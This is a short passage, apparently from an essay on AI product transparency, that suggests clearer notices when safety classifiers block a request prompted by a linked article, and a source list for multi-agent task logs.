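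Users may still misunderstand the cause. Suppose someone asks Claude to summarise a news article that contains a passage on how a computer virus spreads. The classifiers check the article as well as the question, so the article could trigger the switch. The help pages mention this possibility but don't guarantee that the notice will identify the passage, so the user may reword a harmless question several times without success. If the notice said "Something in the linked article triggered this check", the user would know to try another source, and the notice would reveal little about how the classifiers work.

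Assistants that split a task among several agents need more explanation than a label. Since October 2026, ChatGPT users with GPT-6 Pro have been able to open each completed task to see what the agent did. Someone looking for a bad source might have to open every task, and would need to recognise the source as bad. The first layer of explanation could instead list the pages used for the final answer and the agent that opened each one, with the full logs one click away.
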